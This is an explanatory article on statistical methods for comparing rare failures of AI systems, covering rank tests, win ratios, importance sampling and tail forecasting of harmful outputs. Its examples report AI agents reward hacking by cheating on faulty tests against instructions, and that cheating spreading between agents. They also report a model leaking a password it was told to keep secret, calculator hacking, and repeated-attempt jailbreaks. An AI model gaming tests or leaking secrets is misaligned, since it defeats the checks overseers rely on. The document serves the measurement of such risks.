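When AI agents work together, one agent's failure can cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat every time. Among agents with at least one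 cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds.

The gap between 44% and 2% alone doesn't prove that cheating spread, because agents with cheating neighbours might differ in other ways. Smaller experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw provide better evidence of cause. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.

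The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Two systems can therefore differ in how strongly their incidents cluster, which violates the Rosner–Glynn–Lee test's assumption of equal correlation in both groups.

For a comparison between kinds of network, the sample size is the 12 networks, not the roughly 3,000 agents. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. If agents were independent, 300 agents from each kind of network would be enough to make that gap significant. Vaid treats the gap cautiously and notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

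### Using repeated measurements to gain power

Allowing for dependence usually makes p-values larger, but it can also let analysts use data they would otherwise have to leave out. Wei and colleagues describe a test of paid-search advertising with 32 campaigns under a new system and 32 under the old one, each measured daily for 28 days. Treating the 1,792 daily results as independent would have been wrong, because a campaign that does well on Monday will probably do well on Tuesday. Analyzing only the last day would be valid but would ignore the other 27.

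If any two days for the same campaign have correlation ρ, using T days instead of one multiplies the effective sample size by

T / [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

The gain from repeated measurement is the number of days divided by the design effect. With 28 days and a ρ of 0.5, the gain is 1.9, so 64 campaigns are as informative as about 124 measured once. With a ρ of 0.9, the gain is only 1.1.

Analyzing the last day alone gave a p-value of 0.184, while a GEE applied to all 28 days gave 0.051. A version of Wei and colleagues' doubly robust U-statistic for repeated measurements gave 0.045, with an estimated 54% chance that a campaign under the new system did better than one under the old. The same GEE applied to the 28 days before the launch, when there should have been no difference, gave a p-value of 0.82.

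Most of the improvement came from using all the days, and switching to a U-statistic added very little. The difference between 0.051 and 0.045 is negligible, even though only 0.045 is below the usual threshold. Kahan and colleagues' simulations suggest that uncorrected GEEs still reject true null hypotheses slightly too often with about 64 clusters, so a corrected p-value may be a little higher than 0.051.

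In Wei and colleagues' simulations with 200 subjects and log-normal data, the U-statistic detected the effect 85% of the time when it used all the repeated measurements and 78% of the time when it used only the last one, compared with 68% for GEEs. With normal data, GEEs did best at 92%, and the U-statistic did slightly worse with all the measurements (85%) than with only the last one (88%).

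## What a rank test says about the amount of harm

Suppose we swap two losses in the running example, so that version B has the $9,000 loss and version A has the $50 one. A's eight harmful runs now cost $1,410 in total, and B's two cost $200 and $9,000. B's mean loss is $18.40 per run, more than six times A's $2.82, yet the Mann–Whitney test still favours B, and its z changes only from 1.91 to 1.90.

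The swap affects only the 16 pairs in which both runs are harmful. A was worse in nine of them and is now worse in two, so U falls by 7, from 1,501 points above its expected value to 1,494. The exact permutation p-value moves more, from 0.059 to 0.10, because severity breaks ties between equally uneven splits. But any loss above $700 in place of the $9,000 would give the same result, since B's worst run would still rank last. (We treat the runs as independent again here. Clustering would weaken all of this evidence.)

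### Three questions with different answers

| Question | Quantity compared | Worse version after the swap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fails more often? | Incident rate | A, 1.6% v 0.4% | 0.11 (Fisher) |
| Which tends to have worse outcomes? | Probabilistic index | A, 0.506 | 0.10 (Mann–Whitney, permutation) |
| Which does more harm in total? | Mean loss per run | B, $18.40 v $2.82 | 0.94 (permutation of the amounts) |

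A team that has to investigate every incident needs the first answer, and so does a regulator who treats any unauthorised payment as a breach. Whoever pays for the damage needs the third. *Permutation tests for experimental data* argues that researchers should often permute the measured amounts instead of ranks, and that is the right test for an insurer. But these data provide little evidence of a difference in amounts. Whichever version receives the $9,000 loss in a permutation will almost always do worse than the other by at least as much as B did, so the p-value is close to 1.

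It is harder to say who needs the second answer. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test as the default*, suggests that it often suits an individual patient, who will receive a treatment once and wants the better chance of a good result. In Karch's example, one therapy improves a tenth of patients by 20 points and does nothing for the rest, while another improves everyone by one point. The first has twice the average benefit, but the second does better in 90% of pairs. If we read the points as dollars lost, an agent that loses $20 in a tenth of its runs does better in 90% of pairs than one that loses $1 every time, even though its average loss is twice as large.

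For rare failures, the second question is almost the same as the first, because 98% of pairs are ties between harmless runs. Even someone who will use the agent only once may not want the version with the better index. For example, a customer who could afford to lose $700 but not $9,000 should care mainly about the chance of a loss above some limit, which is a fourth question.

### What the Mann–Whitney test assumes when nothing is wrong

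The exact p-value of a Mann–Whitney test depends on the hypothesis that both systems have the same distribution of losses, and an index of one half doesn't guarantee that. For example, if A loses $100 in every run and B loses nothing half the time and $200 the other half, the index is exactly one half even though the distributions are very different.

This matters because the test's standard error is correct only when the distributions are equal. Suppose A's losses all lie close together, in the middle of B's much wider range. Each run of B is then about equally likely to fall above or below nearly all of A's, and the variance of the estimated index is about 1/(4n_B). The Mann–Whitney formula instead gives 1/(12n_A) + 1/(12n_B). The true variance is 1.5 times this value when the groups are the same size, and it can approach three times this value when B has far fewer runs than A. When B has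 far more runs, the formula overstates the variance.

In *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) measured the effect using normal data with equal means. They simulated 100,000 comparisons at the 5% level for each combination of sample sizes.

| Observations, standard deviation 1 | Observations, standard deviation 5 | Type I error rate: Mann–Whitney | Type I error rate: Brunner–Munzel |
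|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 15 | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 8.8% | 3.5% |

Hoeffding's variance formula predicts 17.1%, 7.7% and 0.4% for the first three rows, so this is not a small-sample problem that more data would cure. Karch's simulations show the same thing, with an error rate that stayed near 9% as the samples grew to 1,000 and 2,000. (Karch describes the more variable group as the larger one. The formula gives 3% for that arrangement and 9% for the reverse, so the description is probably the wrong way round.)

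The dangerous case is a small group with widely spread outcomes, which could easily describe a new system that has had little testing.

### The Brunner–Munzel test

The Brunner–Munzel test keeps the estimated index but replaces the standard error:

W = (estimated index − ½) / √(S²_A/n_A + S²_B/n_B)

We used this standard error earlier for a confidence interval on the index, and it doesn't assume equal distributions. For each of A's runs, we calculate the share of B's runs with smaller losses, counting ties as half. S²_A is the sample variance of these shares, and S²_B is the same quantity with A and B swapped. The test compares W with a t-distribution, using a formula for the degrees of freedom like the one in Welch's t-test.

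Using the Brunner–Munzel test instead of the Mann–Whitney test usually loses little power. In Karch's simulations with identical spreads, the two tests differed in power by 1.4 percentage points on average. But the Mann–Whitney test's largest advantage was about 10 points, and it did best on skewed data with unequal groups, which AI losses often look like.

The t-distribution is less reliable for very small samples. If every loss in one group exceeds every loss in the other, both variances are zero and W is undefined. Oku describes a fix that substitutes small positive values. With four losses in each group, the fix gives a p-value of about 0.001, although an exact rank test can't give one below 0.029. Oku also describes a newer, related test called the C² test. Its developers found that it outperformed the Brunner–Munzel test when both groups had at least 15 observations, and they advised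 against using it with fewer. Unlike the Brunner–Munzel test, it stayed accurate at a significance level of 0.005.

In the running example, with 500 runs of each version, the Brunner–Munzel statistic W is 1.90 after the swap, the same as z. With unequal groups and rare failures, the Brunner–Munzel test can do much worse than the Mann–Whitney test it is meant to replace. In the earlier comparison, an old version with 5,000 runs and a new one with 50 both truly fail 2% of the time. If the old version has 100 incidents and the new one has none, W is about 10 and the p-value is practically zero, which falsely indicates a difference, as the t-test did and for the same reason. The Mann–Whitney test gives a z of 1.0 because it pools the two groups to estimate its variance.

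### Permuting W instead of U

A permutation test based on W avoids this mistake. The analyst reassigns the labels as before, but recalculates both the index and its standard error each time, and compares the observed W with the W from each reassignment. Statisticians call a statistic studentized when it is divided by its own estimated standard error. In the example with 5,000 and 50 runs, over a third of the reassignments also put all 100 incidents in the larger group and give the same W of 10, so the p-value is above one third.

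Neubert and Brunner (2007) proposed this version of the rank test in *A studentized permutation test for the non-parametric Behrens–Fisher problem*. Chung and Romano (2013) supplied a general theory in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, which *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016) extends to U-statistics. The test is exact at any sample size if the two distributions are identical. If they differ but the index is one half, the type I error rate approaches 5% as the groups grow, because dividing by the standard error gives W the same bell-shaped distribution before and after the labels are shuffled, whatever the spreads. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the studentized test has the same Pitman efficiency relative to the t-test as the ordinary rank test.

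The guarantee for unequal distributions applies only to large samples. Neubert and Brunner simulated groups of 15 and 7 in which the smaller group had twice the variance, and found an error rate of 5.3% with permutation and 5.9% with the t-distribution. Nowak and colleagues used groups of 10 and 7, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and found an error rate of 6.4% with permutation and 4.3% with a t-distribution that had more cautious degrees of freedom. The usual advice to permute whenever a group has fewer than ten observations is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the intended error rate.

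The choice can matter a good deal when there are only a handful of incidents. For the eight losses we used to introduce the Mann–Whitney test, that test's exact p-value was 0.20. The Brunner–Munzel test gives 0.11 with the t-distribution and 0.14 with the permutation version, which uses all 70 reassignments. The permutation version is the safer default for rare AI failures, because a group that happens to have no incidents doesn't inflate its false-positive rate when the two systems are the same.

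### Rankings that go in a circle

Better standard errors don't change what the index measures, and the index also behaves oddly with three or more systems. Oku's three groups of numbers from earlier can be written on three dice, with each face an equally likely loss in dollars. To show how little the amounts matter, we replace the 9 with 9,000.

| Die | Possible losses | Mean loss | Worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
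| X | $1, $6, $8 | $5 | Z, in 5 of 9 pairs |
| Y | $2, $4, $9,000 | $3,002 | X, in 5 of 9 pairs |
| Z | $3, $5, $7 | $5 | Y, in 5 of 9 pairs |

X is safer than Y on the rank test, Y is safer than Z, and Z is safer than X. If a buyer compares two systems and then compares the safer one with the third, the system left out of the first comparison always wins. A vendor who could choose the order could therefore get Y selected, even though its mean loss is 600 times that of its rivals.

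Comparing means can't produce a circle, because each system gets a single number. Comparing each system with the pooled runs of all three can't produce one either. It would give every die here an index of exactly one half, which shows the tie, but a system's index would then depend on which other systems are in the pool. Circles are unlikely when failures are rare and the plain index is used on all runs, since the index then mostly follows incident rates. They are more likely when analysts compare severity grades among incidents.

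### Putting the worst harm first

AI incidents can involve several kinds of harm at once, such as injury, lost money and exposed records. Medical researchers face the same difficulty in trials that record deaths, disability and side effects. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* describes how Buyse and colleagues extended the Mann–Whitney U-statistic to such data with a method called generalized pairwise comparisons.

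The analyst ranks the outcomes by importance, then compares each run of A with each run of B. The most important outcome on which the two runs differ determines which one did better. If they don't differ on any outcome, the pair is a tie. *Composite endpoints, including patient reported outcomes, in rare diseases* points out that with a single outcome this is the Mann–Whitney test. The analyst can set a threshold in advance, so that a difference of, say, less than $10 counts as a tie.

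Here is a small case with three runs of each version, where injury comes first and money second.

| | B1: injury, $0 | B2: no injury, $500 | B3: no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: no injury, $700 | A better (injury) | B better (money) | B better (money) |
| A2: no injury, $300 | A better (injury) | A better (money) | B better (money) |
| A3: no harm | A better (injury) | A better (money) | Tie |

A does better in five pairs, does worse in three and ties in one. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* gives three ways to summarise this result. The win ratio divides wins by losses, which gives 5/3, or 1.67. The win odds count each tie as half a win for both sides, which gives 5.5/3.5, or 1.57. The net benefit is the share of wins minus the share of losses, which gives 2/9, or 0.22. It is zero when the two sides are even.

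If we compare the same runs by money first and injury second, A1 and A2 both lose to B1, because B1 injured someone but cost nothing. A then does better in three pairs and worse in five, so the win ratio falls to 0.6 and B becomes the safer version.

The objection that the ordering hides a value judgment is therefore correct. Besides putting injury before money, the ordering treats the slightest injury as worse than any financial loss. *Benefit-risk balance of S-1 versus UFT as adjuvant chemotherapy for stage II/III* treats being able to choose the order as an advantage, because patients, physicians and regulators can each state their own priorities. This defence is fair if the analyst fixes the order before the evaluation and reports how the result changes under other reasonable orders. A single win ratio with the order in a footnote would be much less informative.

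"Worst first" can also mislead because the more important outcomes dominate within each pair, but dominate the total only if they are common. This qualifies the argument in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models for Recurrent Event* that the rule makes those outcomes dominate the assessment. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* reanalyses a trial of a procedure to remove blood clots, with survival compared first, then disability, serious adverse events and quality of life. The procedure won 9,666 of 16,000 pairs and lost 6,018, a win ratio of 1.61. Survival accounted for 15.7 of the 22.8 percentage points of net benefit because deaths were frequent enough to decide many pairs.

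In an AI evaluation with one injury in 500 runs, injury would decide only 0.2% of pairs, wherever it ranked in the order of priority. In the swapped example, giving losses above $1,000 top priority wouldn't change the result of any pair, because the $9,000 run already loses all its comparisons.

The win ratio also leaves out ties, which makes the difference between systems look large when failures are rare. After the swap, the win ratio is 4.0 in B's favour, close to the ratio of the incident rates, while the win odds are 1.02. Anyone who saw only the win ratio might conclude that B was four times as safe, although B lost over six times as much money.

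### Can ranks be enough?

The best argument for ranks is that severity is often recorded as a grade, and an average of grades depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to them. Karch demonstrates this with two groups of 10,000 patients and four levels of improvement. When the levels are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, the groups have identical means and the t-test's p-value is above 0.999. When they are coded 0, 2, 3 and 4, the p-value is 0.005. The Mann–Whitney test gives the same result with either coding.

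Such numbers are hard to avoid. Giudici and colleagues propose a score for AI harms that is meant to use only the order of the grades. It is the area under a curve that plots the grades' ranks against the cumulative share of incidents. But the ranks are evenly spaced, so for grades 0 to 5 the area appears to equal (mean grade + ½)/6. By that formula, a category with every incident at grade 1 would score 0.25, and direct environmental harm scores 0.2499.

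A rank test also assigns distances between losses, based on how many runs have each loss. In the running example, the 990 harmless runs share a rank of 495.5 and the harmful runs have ranks 991 to 1,000. The step from no loss to a $20 loss is therefore 495.5 ranks, while the step from $20 to $9,000 is nine. Few people would choose those weights deliberately. This is a serious objection to rank tests when a safety decision depends on rare catastrophes, and neither a studentized test nor a win ratio resolves it.

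The incident rate, mean loss and index don't conflict if A has at least as large a share of runs as B above every possible loss. In that case, A's incident rate and mean loss are at least as high as B's, and its index is at least one half. If the outcomes are grades, A's average is also at least as high as B's under any numbers that preserve the order of the grades. Analysts can check the condition by counting each system's runs above each loss or grade.

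| Runs that lost more than | Original: A | Original: B | After the swap: A | After the swap: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| $100 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $500 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the original data, A looks worse at every threshold, so all three questions have the same answer, however uncertain it is. After the swap, B looks worse at the highest thresholds, and the choice between A and B depends on how much weight the largest losses deserve. One run above $1,000 is far too little evidence to estimate how often B causes such losses. The company would learn more by reading that run's log to see whether B has a fault that A lacks.

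It should also ask whether a $9,000 loss could happen in use. Capping losses in the analysis discards the part that matters most for catastrophes, but a cap enforced by the payment system limits the losses themselves. If that system blocked everything above $1,000, B's two incidents would cost at most $1,200 against $1,410 for A's eight, and A would look worse on all three questions.

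## Measuring something more frequent than the failure itself

In the running example, 1,000 runs produced ten incidents, and the tests treated the other 990 runs as identical. Some of those harmless runs probably came much closer to causing harm than others. If testers give every run or query a graded score for how close it came, they have far more information than the ten incidents provide.

### Scores for harmless runs

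One such score is partial progress. If an unauthorised payment takes five steps, testers can record how many the agent completed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, progress within tasks was more informative than the nine completions. Testers can also score near misses, in which something outside the agent prevented the harm. If the payment system blocked a transfer, they can record how much money the agent tried to send.

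For a language model, the most precise score is usually the probability that it gives a harmful answer to a particular query. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. After 10,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 64%. This difference did not appear when each model gave only its single most likely answer, because both then answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully.

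These probabilities vary enormously between queries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that for most of the models studied, many queries had success probabilities very close to zero, following a power law. When one query has a probability of 0.3 and most of the others are below 0.001, that query dominates the average much as the $9,000 loss did. This happens even though probabilities aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since they can't exceed 1 and so have finite variance. Rank tests limit that query's influence, and ties do little to weaken them because few of the probabilities are exactly zero.

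### Eight queries, three tests

Suppose we know the probability that versions A and B give a harmful answer to each of eight unrelated queries.

| Query | Version A | Version B | A − B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 8 |
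| 6 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 10 |

If the company sampled one answer per query from each version, about two-thirds of evaluations would contain no harmful answer. Testing the probabilities themselves gives the following two-sided p-values.

| Test | On the probabilities | On their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.070 | 0.070 |
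| Signed-rank test | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| Paired t-test | 0.32 | 0.004 |

On the raw probabilities, query 8 supplies 94% of the total difference and nearly all of its variance, so t is 1.08. A single dominant observation always gives a t close to 1. Taking logarithms compares the probabilities by their ratios, which range only from 0.67 to 10. The t-test then becomes the most sensitive of the three tests, but it assumes the log ratios are roughly normal, and eight queries are too few to check that.

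The signed-rank test also depends on the scale, because it ranks the sizes of the differences. Query 4, the only one that favours A, has the fourth-smallest difference in probability but the smallest difference in log probability. Testers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Logarithms are the natural choice if testers expect a change to the model to multiply its probabilities.

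As with dollar losses, though, the mean logarithm doesn't measure total harm. If we swap the two versions' probabilities for query 8, B's expected number of harmful answers becomes more than five times A's, yet the average log ratio still makes A look worse.

The eight queries also have to be independent. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing harmful answers, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a request, and 25 wordings of one request form a cluster rather than 25 independent queries.

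### Estimating a very small probability

With direct sampling, the failure is again often too rare to observe. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a sample of 500 answers will contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. Testers can instead calculate the probability of an exact, prespecified answer from the model's own word probabilities, but most harmful answers can be worded in many ways.

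Importance sampling draws the answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer x receives the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer and q(x) is the same probability for the altered copy. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled.

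Suppose the altered copy answers harmfully a tenth of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Then 500 samples from the copy contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Sampling the original directly would take roughly 550,000 answers to reach the same precision.

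Savings are smaller in practice because the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their direct estimates used 10,000 answers per query, and they excluded any query that produced no harmful answers from the comparison. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would be excluded 37% of the time, so the evidence is weaker for the rarest outputs, where the method would be most useful.

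*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to look for unusually hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. The method repeatedly rewrites part of a story, favours changes that make it harder to read, and corrects for that preference afterwards. With about 400 million generated tokens (words or parts of words), it could measure probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens. Some estimates far out in the tail still changed by nearly their own size when the simulation ran twice as long, so they are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

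This approach needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. Multilevel splitting uses partial progress in the same way. If an outcome requires passing six levels, and a tenth of the attempts that reach each level pass it, the outcome has a probability of one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models to estimate the probabilities of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Some older methods often estimated exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. Splitting was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally. The method that overestimated could do better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, so an auditor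 looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

### Forecasting the worst query in deployment

A model may face billions of queries after release, and its worst response may come from a query unlike anything in the evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst query will be.

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful output for each of m test queries.
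2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all queries would exceed each one. The i-th highest score has a share of about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from the line before it.) Converting ψ back to a probability gives the forecast.

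The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent values approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which log S is approximately linear in the tail.

Suppose that for version C of a model, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-100-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-million chance. In base 10, −log p falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If ψ follows a straight line, it rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so −log p keeps falling by a quarter, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries, 3.4 at 100,000 and 2.5 at a million. The worst query in a deployment of a million would then have about a one-in-340 chance of producing a harmful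 answer, although 1,000 test queries answered once each would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

The same line gives two other forecasts. Solving it for S gives the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Combining the forecast tail with the observed probabilities gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

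Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed the true probability by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

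Forecasts were more accurate with more test queries. They were also more accurate for the share of queries above a threshold, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment that estimated probabilities by sampling whole answers, the average error for the worst query was only 0.17. Those probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred answers per query, which limited how wrong the forecasts could be. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion would have to extrapolate by six.

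### Why a two-sample test can't replace the forecast

A two-sample test can show that one version is worse on queries like those in the evaluation, but not how large a risk will become outside the range of the data or whether the versions will change order. The next table compares version C with a version D whose −log p starts at 7 and falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query: C | D |
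|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 740 |

D looks worse in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, and a rank test with enough data would confirm it. But beyond about 10,000 queries, C's worst query is riskier than D's. No p-value from the evaluation would reveal this reversal, because it depends on the slope of the tail and on the assumption that the slope stays the same.

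Similar reversals occur in real data. Feng, Liu and colleagues studied how often attackers obtain a harmful answer when they can try repeatedly, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). One attack method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often within 15 attempts. They fitted a Beta distribution to the success probabilities of different requests, which implies that the share of requests still unsuccessful after N attempts falls roughly as N to the power −α, where α is one of the distribution's two parameters. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. In simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fitting the distribution this way took 100 to 10,000 times less computation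 than fitting a line to the overall success rates.

Forecasts are less dependable for choosing between two options. Jones and colleagues used theirs to predict which of two query-writing models would find the riskier query on a fixed budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

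### When the score misses the harm

A graded score is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm. An agent that completes four of the five steps of an unauthorised payment and then asks for permission gets a high partial-progress score, but it may be safer than one that usually does nothing and occasionally completes all five.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how large such a gap can be in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They told a model to keep a password secret and scored each query by the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. In 8,064 longer replies, the model revealed the password 388 times. The score missed 170 of those leaks (44%) because the password appeared only after the first token. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem in their main experiments, which measured the probability of one particular sentence and so missed replies that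 gave the same information in other words.

A judge model that reads the whole answer avoids this but makes its own mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate. Taking more samples reduces the random error in this estimate but doesn't remove the bias.

### When test queries differ from real ones

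The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a test set can miss a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, unusually effective queries made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 queries would contain none of these 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one 94% of the time. If the test set contained none, the fitted line would describe only the ordinary queries.

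They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply began with an offensive word as the risk score. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same pool. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error. It is also the opposite of the usual bias, because when the tail is straight, random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high.

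Angell and colleagues got better results when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. The experiment shows that the method can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting responses to new requests.

Drawing the queries from actual use reduces the mismatch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rate after release. This measures frequencies directly, without extrapolating a tail. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly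 84% of the time.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. Realistic queries are therefore not enough if an agent's tools behave differently in the test than in real use.

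### Too few points in the tail

A line fitted to ten points is very uncertain. Even an efficient fit would leave the slope with a standard error of about a third of its value. For version C, the forecast for a million queries is one in 340. Moving the slope by one standard error changes that to one in 80 in one direction and one in 2,100 in the other, even if we knew the one-in-1,000 point exactly.

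Lowering the threshold to include more of the highest scores reduces this uncertainty but may introduce bias. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the theoretical curve may not describe the tail accurately that far down.

A tail model can fit the data well and still give a misleading comparison. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared the toxicity of one model's answers with and without random noise added to its inputs, using the tail index (1/α for a Pareto tail). With 2,000 prompts, and so 100 answers in the top 5%, the index appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The fits to the smaller samples had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

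The scale of the score caused another false result. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and bunch up near 1. For four models, the raw scores gave tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate an infinite or nearly infinite mean, an impossible result for a score that can't exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), the indices were close to zero or slightly negative, which indicates light tails. One pair of models still appeared to differ at one of the five thresholds Zhou tried, but the difference did not hold at neighbouring thresholds.

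By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 between two light tails with 80% power takes at least 1,570 tail observations per model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the tail is the top 5%. Distinguishing the slopes of versions C and D is easier because we assume that both tails are straight, but it would still take about 240 tail observations per version. If the top 5% of queries already followed the line, this would require 4,800 queries per version, which is about the number of runs needed to detect a fall in the incident rate from 1% to 0.5%.
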